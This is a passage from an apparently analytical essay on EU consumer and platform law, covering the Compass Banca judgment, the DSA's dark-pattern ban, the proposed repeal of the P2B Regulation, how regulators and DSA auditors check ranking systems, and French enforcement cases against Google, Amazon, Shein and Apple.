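In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), the Court of Justice had to decide how irrational the average consumer may be. An Italian lender offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's consumer authority feared that borrowers would think they had to take the insurance to get the loan, and wanted the lender to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. The authority relied on framing, people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are presented differently. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a European consumer law blog, pointed out that the Court used "framing" to mean the sales practice, although the word usually refers to the bias.

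The judgment of 14 November 2024 kept the reasonably well-informed consumer as the standard. It also accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions and that authorities may take them into account, according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025). But the mere risk of a bias doesn't make a practice unfair. The authority must have "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the consumer's behaviour in the particular situation, as Hinrichs and De Hert explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025).

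The Court therefore refused to treat a joint offer of a loan and unrelated insurance as always unfair. But once an authority proves that such an offer is unfair, it may order a reasonable pause between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a "cautious update" of the benchmark, which seems right. Companies can no longer answer every behavioural argument by pointing out that the average consumer is observant and careful. But an authority challenging the booking site's "Recommended" order can't just cite research showing that people favour the first result in a list. It needs evidence about this particular order, label and group of travellers. The site may well have already run such a test to decide which screen earns more, but the authority would have to obtain the results or run its own.

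### The gap in the DSA's ban on dark patterns

Article 25 of the DSA protects everyone who uses a platform, including businesses, and doesn't use the average consumer as its benchmark. It covers any free and informed decision, not just decisions about buying. A regulator must prove that the interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to decide. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent, because a recital describes dark patterns as practices that do this "either on purpose or in effect".

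On paper, this should be the easiest way to stop manipulative design. But article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR, and between them these two laws cover most of what a commercial platform shows to consumers. Four screens on a booking site show where the line falls:

- A traveller sees a false warning that only one room is left. The UCPD covers this, so article 25 does not apply.
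- A banner makes it easy to accept tracking and tiresome to refuse. To the extent that the GDPR governs the consent, article 25 does not apply.
- The site tricks a hotel manager into a more expensive commission plan. The UCPD protects only consumers, so article 25 applies, provided the problem isn't one of personal data.
- The site hides the button for reporting illegal content. Article 25 probably applies, because the decision to report has little to do with buying anything.

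The meaning of "covered by" also matters. An authority might fail to prove that an assistant or website materially distorts the average consumer's decision by asking the traveller three times whether they are really sure about the cheaper hotel. In that case, the UCPD does not prohibit the repeated question. If "covered by" means within the UCPD's scope, article 25 cannot apply either, and the practice is lawful under both. If it means prohibited by the UCPD, article 25 can still apply. The second reading gives better protection, but the first fits the words more naturally. The first reading also produces an odd result, because article 25(3) lists repeated requests for a choice the user has already made among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines.

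The exclusion also affects who can act. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the DSA, but if the UCPD covers a dark pattern, national authorities handle the case. The Commission can still apply article 25 to some designs, as it did in December 2025 with the paid blue checkmarks on X.

A second gap is that article 25 applies only to online platforms, so a hotel chain selling its own rooms may use the same design without breaching it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would close both gaps with a ban that applies to every trader who has an online interface.

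EU laws also describe dark patterns inconsistently, which adds to the uncertainty. The law firm Goodwin found verbs including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort". It warned that a cumbersome cancellation process might count as manipulation under the DSA or the GDPR yet be permissible under the UCPD. Goodwin advises businesses and so has an interest in stressing uncertainty, but article 25(2) of the DSA supports its warning.

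### The Commission's own reviews

The Commission's first review of the P2B Regulation, in September 2023, found that it had brought some benefits, but that platforms didn't fully comply and many businesses didn't know their rights. A hotel owner who doesn't know that platforms must describe their ranking in the terms of service gains little from that duty. CNNum and the Conseil d'État had seen a similar problem with notices to consumers, though the businesses here were professionals with money at stake.

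In October 2024 the Commission published its Digital Fairness Fitness Check, an evaluation of the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the directive on unfair contract terms. As summarised in the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, it concluded that the three laws remained relevant but had only partly achieved a high level of consumer protection. Consumers still faced deceptive and addictive designs, personalisation that exploited their vulnerabilities, and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The Commission blamed insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty, diverging national rules and a lack of incentives for traders to do more than the minimum.

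The Fitness Check estimated the harm to consumers at €7.9 billion or more a year, and businesses' costs of complying with the three laws at no more than €737 million. Compliance appears to cost far less than the harm, but the figures don't show how much of that harm stricter rules would prevent. They also don't separate out the harm from biased ranking, which consumers rarely notice and so can't easily report in a survey.

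Both sides of the debate over new legislation can draw on these findings. In the Commission's consultation, which closed in October 2025, consumer organisations called for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very limited need for them. A new prohibition would soon be weakly enforced too if enforcement were the whole problem, but enforcement is weak partly because of the burden of proof. *Compass Banca*, which came six weeks after the Fitness Check, confirmed how much an authority has to prove under the general clause.

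### The proposal to repeal the P2B Regulation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws to reduce the burden on businesses. A few provisions would remain in force until the end of 2032, including those on suspending a business, handling its complaints and enforcement. They do not include the ranking duty in article 5 or the duty to describe self-preferencing in article 7.

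The Commission's main argument is that the DSA and the DMA already largely cover the P2B Regulation's aims and content, so keeping all three adds paperwork for little extra protection. This is broadly true for ranking on a large marketplace, since article 27 of the DSA already requires the platform to publish its main ranking parameters.

Elsewhere, the DSA and DMA overlap less with the P2B Regulation. Article 27 of the DSA does not cover most small platforms or comparison sites that fall outside the DSA, whereas article 5 of the P2B Regulation has no exemption for small companies. Nothing in the DSA replaces article 7 of the P2B Regulation, and the DMA's ban on self-preferencing binds only gatekeepers. Without article 7, a medium-sized booking site could put its own hotel first and not tell the other hotels, as long as it told consumers what consumer law requires.

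Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands opposed full repeal in an informal negotiating document, the *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, though they accepted that some provisions overlap. They argued that articles 5 and 7 expose hidden practices, which also helps the authorities that enforce the DMA and competition law. They also wanted to keep enforcement close to the businesses concerned. Each country can act for its own hotels under the P2B Regulation, whereas the DSA usually leaves supervision to the country where the platform is established, and the DMA leaves it to the Commission. Some of the four governments reported "a notable number" of complaints about ranking and self-preferencing. They gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much businesses use the rules, but their account suggests that awareness has grown since the 2023 review.

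Repealing the P2B Regulation would also create a technical problem because the DMA takes its definition of a search engine from that regulation, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. Göhsl thinks legislators would have to renegotiate the DMA before the repeal, and that they need to do so anyway to adapt it to AI. The Commission's proposal would postpone the problem by keeping the borrowed definitions until 2032.

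The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, has moved towards the four countries' position. The Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026) reports that by 1 June 2026 its members had largely converged on the P2B provisions, although many complained that the omnibus as a whole lacked an impact assessment. Ten days later, the Council's presidency proposed reviewing the remaining P2B articles every three years (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

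A leaked compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), also from June, would amend the regulation instead of repealing it. It would keep the articles on terms and conditions, suspensions, ranking, self-preferencing, complaints and enforcement, with no end date. The governments behind the non-paper would get nearly everything they asked for, but not article 10, which makes a platform justify any clause that stops a hotel from offering a lower price elsewhere. The text would also delete article 14, which lets trade associations go to court on behalf of businesses, so a small hotel that fears retaliation from a booking site would depend more on its national authority.

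The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position probably keeps the ranking articles, given the convergence in June. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. The two institutions will therefore miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set. Until they agree on a text, the whole P2B Regulation remains in force, and the €125 hotel can still check a booking site's terms to see how paying would affect its ranking.

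## How regulators and auditors check ranking systems

A hotel owner who reads a booking site's terms learns how the operator describes its ranking, but not whether the description is true. There are four ways to find out what a platform actually does, each relying on different evidence.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the published explanation | Terms of service, help pages, labels | Missing, vague or contradictory statements | Whether the ranking works as described |
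| Collecting results from outside | Searches, test accounts, automatic collection of web pages | The order, prices and labels that users see | The reason for the order |
| Inspecting documents and code | Contracts, emails, software, ranking data | What the company intended, and sometimes how much a payment counts | Anything the company didn't keep or hand over |
| Commissioning an independent audit | Access to staff, records and systems, and a standard to judge them by | An opinion on each legal duty | Anything the auditor didn't test or the standard leaves out |

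Suppose a booking company states in its terms that commission plays a minor part in its site's "Recommended" order. An inspector who reads the terms can object that "minor" is vague. If the inspector also records 2,000 searches for rooms in Lyon, they might find that hotels paying 15% commission appear six places higher on average than similar hotels paying 10%. The company can answer that the higher-paying hotels have better photographs and cancel fewer bookings. Settling the matter requires rerunning the site's formula with every commission set to the same rate, which takes access to the formula and its data.

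### Checking from the outside

An inspector can easily check that a platform publishes explanations, but that check won't reveal whether they are wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the notes in which TikTok explains why it recommends a video. Accounts that had never commented on anything received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw.

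Europe's consumer authorities looked at how websites behave in a sweep whose results the European Commission published on 30 January 2023. In a sweep, authorities in many countries examine the same kind of website at about the same time. This one involved 23 EU member states, Norway and Iceland, and covered 399 online shops selling goods from clothes to electronics. The inspectors looked for three dark patterns:

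- **Fake countdown timers:** 42 shops set false deadlines for buying a product.
- **Steering:** 54 shops used design or wording to push consumers towards subscriptions, or more expensive products or delivery options.
- **Hidden information:** 70 shops hid or played down facts such as delivery costs or the existence of a cheaper option. Of these, 23 did so to get consumers into a subscription.

148 shops (37%) used at least one of the patterns, and some used more than one. The inspectors also checked the apps of 102 shops and found the patterns in 27 of them.

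Authorities in 25 countries could run the same check because all three patterns can be detected on screen. An inspector can reload a page and see whether the countdown starts again. Identifying steering takes more judgement, so the steering count of 54 is less certain than the countdown count of 42. The sweep did not test whether payments changed the order in which shops listed their products, and inspecting one page at a time could not have shown this.

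Investigators need many results to study a ranking from outside. The DGCCRF, for example, collected Google's hotel ratings. Researchers often use sock puppets, which are fake accounts run by scripted software. If two accounts differ only in their stated age, a consistent difference in the content they receive probably comes from age. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) applied this method to TikTok's advertising to minors, and researchers have begun to test AI assistants in similar ways. However, Solarova and colleagues warn that details such as session length can change the conclusions.

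Complaints help authorities decide where to look. SignalConso, the website the DGCCRF launched in 2020, has received more than 1.7 million consumer reports, over half of them about online purchases, according to France's note in the OECD's *L’articulation entre politique de la concurrence et politique à l'égard des consommateurs* (2026). Consumers can report problems they notice, such as parcels that never arrive or subscriptions they can't cancel, but a traveller who never saw the €125 hotel wouldn't know to complain about the ranking.

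### TransAlgo and PEReN

France saw early on that its inspectors would need technical help. After the 2016 law, Inria, the national research institute for computer science, proposed TransAlgo, a shared platform for software tools that examine algorithms. Five working groups were to produce the tools, including one on ranking and recommendation and others on bias in machine learning and the protection of personal data. Shared tools make outside tests easier to repeat, but a research project can't compel a platform to hand over data or even to allow automated collection.

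The French government created the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) on 31 August 2020, ActuIA reported. PEReN is a state unit that analyses how platforms work and provides data science expertise to the authorities that regulate them, but it does not issue fines itself.

PEReN soon had trouble getting data from platforms. According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale in 2021, one platform had refused to let it use the interface through which academic researchers can request data. Platforms' terms of service also expressly banned automatic collection. Parliament responded with article 36 of *LOI no 2021-1382 du 25 octobre 2021* (2021), which lets PEReN automatically collect publicly accessible data for its experiments, even if a platform's terms of service forbid it. A decree of August 2025 sets out the methods PEReN may use.

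PEReN could use this power to record the order of hotels in Lyon every hour for a month, but not to see the commissions, which are not public. An authority that wants the contracts has to use its own powers to get them.

### Looking inside the company

According to the DGCCRF's *Bilan d'activité 2020*, its investigators can enter business premises, obtain documents and summon people. They can also ask a judge to authorise a search in which they may seize digital files. A contract that promises a hotel a better position for an extra 5% commission could be stronger evidence of paid ranking than thousands of recorded searches.

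The Commission has similar powers over very large platforms and search engines under the DSA. It can demand data and require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender systems. It can also interview people, inspect premises and order access to databases and algorithms. A company that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover.

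These powers already apply to Booking.com, and in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*).

Even the source code may not explain a ranking. The social network X has published much of the software behind its feed, about 615,000 lines. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision in the finished feed back to the component that made it. They found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 by default, but X can override that factor in the live system, so a reader can't tell how large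 the reduction is in practice.

The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has made this worse by using its language model, Grok, in moderation and ranking while keeping the model's prompts and weights secret. Outsiders also can't confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. A booking site's published code might multiply each hotel's score by a "commission factor" but keep the factor's value in a separate file. An inspector would then know that commission affects the ranking, but would need the file to find out how much.

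Independent researchers can also, in principle, get access to a platform's data. Under article 40(4) of the DSA, they apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and show that they need the data to study systemic risks, which are broad harms that a very large service may cause in the EU. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets. Systemic risks under the DSA include harm to consumer protection, so a study of commissions and hotel rankings could qualify. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the article doesn't exclude source code, although the DSA doesn't mention it.

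The detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025, so it has had little time to produce results. A separate rule, article 40(12), lets researchers access public data without going through the full procedure. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, against X, was partly for obstacles to that access.

### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to commission an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes wherever the opinion isn't fully positive. Within a month, the company must report how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. It later publishes the documents.

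The Commission's delegated regulation covers how auditors should work. Auditors need relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, but the regulation doesn't specify how much is sufficient. They must analyse algorithmic systems, and test them if they still have reasonable doubts.

An auditor can check the company's internal controls, such as a procedure for updating the ranking explanation whenever engineers change the formula. The auditor can also test the result directly by comparing the explanation with the actual ranking, which auditors call substantive testing. In the first round of audits, in 2024, auditors followed a general standard for audits of non-financial information, which lets them inspect records, watch staff, interview people, ask third parties for confirmation, and repeat a procedure themselves.

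Solarova and colleagues argue that this toolkit suits systems that change slowly, such as accounts. A ledger control that works today will probably work tomorrow, whereas a platform may continually retrain and adjust its recommender. They recommend adding simulated users, which could check the system's behaviour repeatedly.

The audits also cover only DSA duties. An auditor of a booking site has to examine the site's explanation of its main ranking parameters. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the site broke consumer law by hiding a paid position, which is what matters most to the traveller in Lyon.

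### What the auditors concluded

The newest round was still coming out on 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The latest full count comes from the 2025 round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and gives these shares for the duties closest to platform loyalty:

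| Duty under the DSA | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 25(1): no manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Article 27(1): publish the main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Article 27(2): explain which criteria matter most and why | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Article 27(3): let users change their options | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
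| Article 38: offer an option without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

KPMG has audited TikTok and AliExpress, so it is not a neutral observer, but its figures are useful. They appear to show quick progress. A year earlier, about 26% of the opinions on article 25 were negative, as were 22% on article 38 and between 13% and 25% on the parts of article 27.

Some of the progress is surely real, because platforms have published new explanations and added options. But KPMG also found that many services still give too little detail about how they weight their parameters. Article 27 requires them to explain this, yet no auditor gave a negative opinion on it. A platform can evidently receive a "positive with comments" opinion even if its explanation leaves out much of what a user or hotel would want to know.

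The only negative opinion on article 25 concerned endless scrolling and time-limited promotional offers. In other cases, auditors often recommended better documentation and internal procedures for reviewing designs. Such procedures might prevent some dark patterns, but having them doesn't prove that users choose freely.

Auditors often describe their tests in little detail. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors in the 2024 round checked whether users could control their recommendations. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY looked at the recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced the system, but gave no measure of how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that an option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it lacked the evidence to determine whether the options had worked throughout the audit period.

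TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed on evidence that was no stronger. If that pattern continues, a careful auditor makes its client look worse than a careless one does. (Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they could see.)

### Who defines compliance

An auditor must decide what a vague duty requires before judging whether a company complied with it. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY often copied the law's wording into its Facebook report as the test of compliance, and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. In effect, Facebook helped set the standard for its own audit. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

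In 2024, Facebook and Instagram let users choose recommendations that weren't based on profiling, but campaigners complained that the apps didn't remember the choice, so users had to keep making it. EY, Meta's auditor, did not mention the problem. Meta complied with article 38 of the Digital Services Act if the article requires only that the option exist, but probably didn't if the choice must also last. An Amsterdam court took the stricter view in October 2025, when it ordered Meta in preliminary proceedings to preserve users' choices.

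Auditors now have a public standard for the duty to offer a ranking option without profiling. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling, and honour their choice. While the option without profiling is on, platforms should also stop collecting and processing data for profiling the user. An auditor can test each of these points. There is no equally detailed standard for how much a platform must reveal about the weight of its ranking parameters.

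### When auditors decline to conclude

In the 2025 round, auditors reached no conclusion on article 25 for 15% of services. The share was 17% or 18% for the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and 24% for researchers' access to public data. KPMG's headline figure of 79% positive opinions on individual duties excludes these cases.

When auditors did not reach a conclusion, the usual reason was that the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors not to reach a conclusion in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

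Holznagel finds no basis in article 37 for auditors to skip a duty. In 2024, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the ban on dark patterns, even though it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. The auditors' argument is weak because an auditor can nearly always imagine evidence held by somebody else, and can limit its opinion to the evidence it has examined. Skipping duties also removes the outside check from those that a regulator has found most worrying.

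Auditors don't treat investigations consistently. In 2025, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but it received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Critics also object that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who depends on a client may go easy on it, a danger they call audit capture. Their best example is X, whose first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice and gave negative opinions on how X handled systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the next round, X hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

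The DSA bars audit fees that depend on the result, restricts auditors' other work for the same client, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years. Some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. Paid auditors also don't always please their clients. In 2025, they gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion. Scott and Jahangir reported that in the 2026 round, FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing age checks across its site, and Pornhub received a negative rating on protecting minors for the second year running.

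Under the delegated regulation, auditors are to draw on information from the company, including the benchmarks it uses. Holznagel reads this as covering measurements, and thinks auditors must still interpret the law. Solarova and colleagues want clearer standards, but concede that rigid ones could fit some platforms badly and soon become outdated.

These replies answer the objection that payment corrupts every audit, but a company that dislikes a strict auditor can still look for a milder one. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms and publicly funded audit bodies as alternatives. Rotation alone would do little if the company still chose the next firm. If a regulator assigned auditors and charged the platforms, companies would lose that choice. Even then, auditors would need a definition of compliance that the platform hadn't written.

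### Which evidence regulators have used

In the ranking cases whose evidence is public, regulators have relied heavily on material they collected or demanded themselves. For its 2017 decision on Google's comparison shopping service, the Commission obtained about 1.7 billion search queries and their results. It combined them with internal company documents, traffic data, and experiments on how a result's position affects clicks. With this evidence, the Commission could show where Google placed its rivals and how that affected their traffic. In France, the DGCCRF used hotel ratings it had collected itself as evidence in its case against Google.

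Requests for information have been the usual first step under the DSA. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 by January 2026, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Five of those investigations had reached preliminary findings of a breach, two had ended in binding commitments, and one in a fine. Most of the others were still open, so the low number of finished cases reflects the pace of enforcement more than the value of the answers. Recommender systems were the second most common subject of the requests, after systemic risk.

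The influence of audits is harder to trace. The Commission receives every audit report and may use one to decide what to ask, but it bases its decisions on its own findings. FTI criticized X over systemic risks, but the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. Its investigation into the systemic risks was still open at the time.

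## What enforcement in France achieved

After 2016, French authorities won money and changes from Google, Amazon and Shein, but under laws other than article L.111-7, the Consumer Code's platform-loyalty article. Very few sanctions are on record under that article.

### The sanction record of article L.111-7

The best evidence is a survey that the DGCCRF published on 21 April 2020, a little over two years after the detailed rules took effect. The DGCCRF checked 44 platforms and found that 32 (73%) broke the rules. According to *The DGCCRF and Online Platforms’ Duty to Inform Consumers* by Gallage-Alwis and Massé, it responded with 21 administrative measures, 8 warnings and 4 reports that could lead to fines. Public sources don't show whether any of the four reports ended in a fine. No well-known French judgment has settled what "loyal, clear and transparent" ranking information requires.

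The 73% failure rate among platforms is high compared with other DGCCRF inspections. When its inspectors visited more than 9,000 businesses in the summer of 2020, with a focus on restaurants, tourist accommodation and leisure, they found problems at 27%. But the platform survey was small, and its rate would overstate the problem if the DGCCRF chose platforms it already suspected.

The platforms said that the rules were too recent and that nobody had told them exactly what to do. The DGCCRF answered that it had consulted widely and sent operators a letter about their obligations. Some platforms had put the ranking information in their general terms and conditions, believing that this counted as the dedicated section the decree required. Others refused to define their ranking criterion precisely because they considered it a trade secret. The DGCCRF replied that they could define the criterion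 and name its main parameters without revealing any trade secrets. None of these disputes was about whether a platform's description of its ranking was true.

The number of possible fines was small partly because the DGCCRF escalates in steps. Its 2020 activity report describes warnings for minor breaches that come from ignorance or carelessness, then orders to comply, and then fines or court action. Starting with the milder responses is reasonable when a duty is new. Most platforms corrected their sites quickly, although Gallage-Alwis and Massé added that many had still not acted.

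The inspectors who check platform notices also have to deal with dangerous toys, fake organic food and much else. The DGCCRF's *Bilan d'activité 2019* mentions 140,000 checks on businesses a year. The amount of online commerce to police has also grown. According to France's note to the OECD, a November 2025 report on consumer protection in the digital era by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, found that 77% of people in France had bought something online in 2024, up from 54% ten years earlier.

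In serious cases, an authority can also turn to the law on misleading commercial practices, which carries heavier penalties. Grant Thornton (2022) noted that a marketplace that omits certain information required by article L.111-7 risks both an administrative fine and prosecution for a misleading commercial practice. French courts can set the criminal fine as high as 10% of a company's average annual turnover, compared with a fixed maximum of €375,000 under the loyalty article. This probably explains part of the thin enforcement record under that article, since the worst offenders would appear in the statistics for misleading practices.

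Publicity might have made up for the low fines. The final text of the good-practice article (French Business Law, *Article L111-7-1 of the French Consumer Code*) still required publication of a list of platforms that broke their obligations, but it is unclear from the public record whether such a list ever appeared.

### Google's hotel stars

The DGCCRF's best-known platform case began with complaints from hotel owners. The tourism agency Atout France awards French hotels one to five stars, the country's only official classification. Google displayed its own ratings, also from one to five stars. According to Holroyd's *France fines Google €1.1 million for 'misleading' consumers with its hotel rankings*, Google based these ratings on several sources, including Atout France's ratings and information from hoteliers. A hotel with four official stars could therefore appear on Google with three.

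In 2019 and 2020, the DGCCRF used software to collect Google's ratings for more than 7,500 establishments and compare them with the official stars. It concluded that Google had misled travellers about the standard they could expect when they booked, and had harmed hotels that it showed in a lower category than their official one. In 2020 it sent its findings to the Paris public prosecutor. With the prosecutor's agreement, Google Ireland and Google France accepted a criminal settlement of €1.1 million, which the DGCCRF announced on 15 February 2021.

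Google had changed the display well before then. It began correcting its practices in September 2019, after the investigation had started, and now shows Atout France's rating whenever it tells users how many stars a French hotel has. Guests can still rate hotels as they like.

The DGCCRF's case was about the number of stars Google displayed for a hotel. People often describe it as a case about rankings, partly because the French word *classement* means both a ranking and a rating. The DGCCRF made no finding on whether the hotels appeared in the right order, and did not accuse Google of selling stars or of favouring hotels that paid commission.

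The official star ratings made the case provable. Anyone could look up every hotel's correct number of stars, so mismatches were matters of fact, and a program could count thousands of them. The DGCCRF didn't need Google's formula, its contracts or evidence of intent. Google could have argued that its own method gave travellers a better idea of a hotel's quality, but that would hardly have excused using the official word and scale for something else.

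There is no official ranking of hotels in Lyon to use as a benchmark, so even 75,000 results wouldn't prove a site's order wrong. A light sleeper and someone catching a train at six in the morning should see different results, and a site that puts the €140 hotel above the €125 one can always cite some advantage of the more expensive hotel.

The DGCCRF relied on France's ban on misleading commercial practices, which implements the UCPD. Article L.111-7 would have fitted poorly, because it requires platforms to describe their ranking and disclose payments, whereas Google had used a label that gave a false impression. In terms of the Lyon example, the DGCCRF enforced the demand for truth. It also obtained about three times the maximum fine under article L.111-7.

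Because the case ended in a settlement, other platforms learned little about where a confusing display becomes a misleading one. The hotels got a corrected display but, under the announced terms, no compensation. A December 2020 law has since expanded the DGCCRF's settlement powers. Its settlements can now require a company to change its conduct and compensate consumers, and it can settle administrative cases as well as criminal ones.

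Google changed the stars about 17 months before the DGCCRF announced the payment, which suggests that the investigation influenced Google more than the payment did. Google probably had little reason to resist, since it could replace one set of stars with another without losing an obvious source of revenue. A site that earns commission from its ranking would have more reason to resist.

### Amazon's contracts with sellers

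Amazon did contest a case about its terms for businesses that sell on amazon.fr. French commercial law forbids a company from imposing terms on its trading partners that create a "significant imbalance" between the two sides' rights and obligations. This general clause protects businesses and is separate from the loyalty duty.

After an investigation in 2015 and 2016, the economy minister sued three Amazon companies in July 2017, challenging eleven clauses and asking for a fine of €9.5 million. On 2 September 2019 the Paris commercial court found seven of the clauses unbalanced and imposed a fine of €4 million. It gave Amazon 180 days to stop applying those clauses, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay. The judgment became final.

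The DGCCRF began examining Amazon's contracts again in May 2020. By the time it finished, the P2B Regulation had also come into force, and on 15 December 2021 the DGCCRF ordered Amazon to bring its terms into line with both laws. The order listed twenty points and gave Amazon three months to comply, after which it would owe a penalty of €90,000 a day for up to 183 days, or at most €16.47 million.

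Amazon challenged the order, and the Tribunal administratif de Paris, in *Société Amazon EU SARL* (2025), upheld part of it. The court cut the daily penalty to €50,000, which brings the maximum down to €9.15 million over the same period. It annulled the findings of imbalance on five sets of clauses, including those on Amazon's guarantee to buyers and its alleged interference in sellers' prices. It also ruled that the DGCCRF had gone too far by applying the P2B Regulation to sellers based outside the EU. (The judgment concerned the order and the daily rate. Collecting a penalty takes a separate decision.)

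Two of the disputed clauses show how much the type of rule matters. One limited Amazon's liability for goods damaged in its warehouses. The DGCCRF called it unbalanced, but lost because it hadn't shown that such terms were unusual in logistics. The other clause named a single organisation for mediation, and the P2B Regulation requires a platform to name at least two mediators. Amazon argued that the organisation had 64 mediators working in more than twenty languages, but the court held that the regulation requires two organisations and ruled for the DGCCRF.

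Rules that set a number are easy to enforce, but they aren't always the ones that matter most to sellers. It is unclear what a seller gains from a second mediation organisation when the first has 64 mediators, whereas liability for broken stock could be a significant cost for a small business. An authority that enforced only numerical rules would win more cases but might help fewer people.

The dispute took about ten years, from the first investigation to the 2025 judgment. During that time Amazon could rewrite its contracts at any time, and the DGCCRF had to investigate the new versions.

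### Cases from 2025

In July 2025 France fined the fashion retailer Shein €40 million for misleading practices, largely over fake discounts. As with Google's stars, the authority had a benchmark. In most cases, EU law defines the earlier price in an advertised reduction as the lowest price of the previous 30 days, so an inspector with price records can check whether a discount is genuine.

A competition case from March 2025 came closer to the conflict of interest in the Lyon example. Apple requires other companies' apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them for advertising. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the system's design neither necessary nor proportionate. According to France's note to the OECD, other publishers had to show users a second consent window, and Apple's own apps did not face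 the same conditions. The authority fined Apple €150 million. In this case, the authority could use Apple's treatment of itself as the benchmark for its treatment of other companies.

That comparison works when a platform favours its own products. It doesn't work for two independent hotels, of which only one pays commission.

The SREN law of 2024 added a French provision on self-preferencing in business software and cloud services. The Autorité de la concurrence (2026) reports that neither the minister nor any company had referred a case under it by 21 November 2025. The provision was only eighteen months old by then, but it also requires proof of an anticompetitive aim or effect, so companies have little reason to use it instead of an ordinary competition complaint.

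### Platforms based in another member state

Most of the platforms that matter to French consumers have their European base outside France: Google in Ireland, Amazon in Luxembourg, Booking.com in the Netherlands. Under the e-commerce directive of 2000, the country where an online service is established supervises it, and other member states may not restrict it with their own rules in the field the directive covers. Another state may make an exception for "a given" service, for example to protect consumers. Unless the case is urgent, it must first notify the Commission and ask the home country to act.

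Austria tested that exception with a law requiring large platforms to set up procedures for complaints about illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, all based in Ireland, objected. In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), on 9 November 2023, the Court of Justice held that the exception covers measures against a particular service, not general rules for a whole category of services.

On 30 May 2024 the Court applied the same reasoning to Italy, in cases that Airbnb, Amazon, Expedia, Google and others had brought. Italy had required online intermediaries to join a register, report on their finances and contribute to the cost of supervision. It argued that it needed these rules to enforce the P2B Regulation. The Court held that Italy could not impose them on companies established in other member states.

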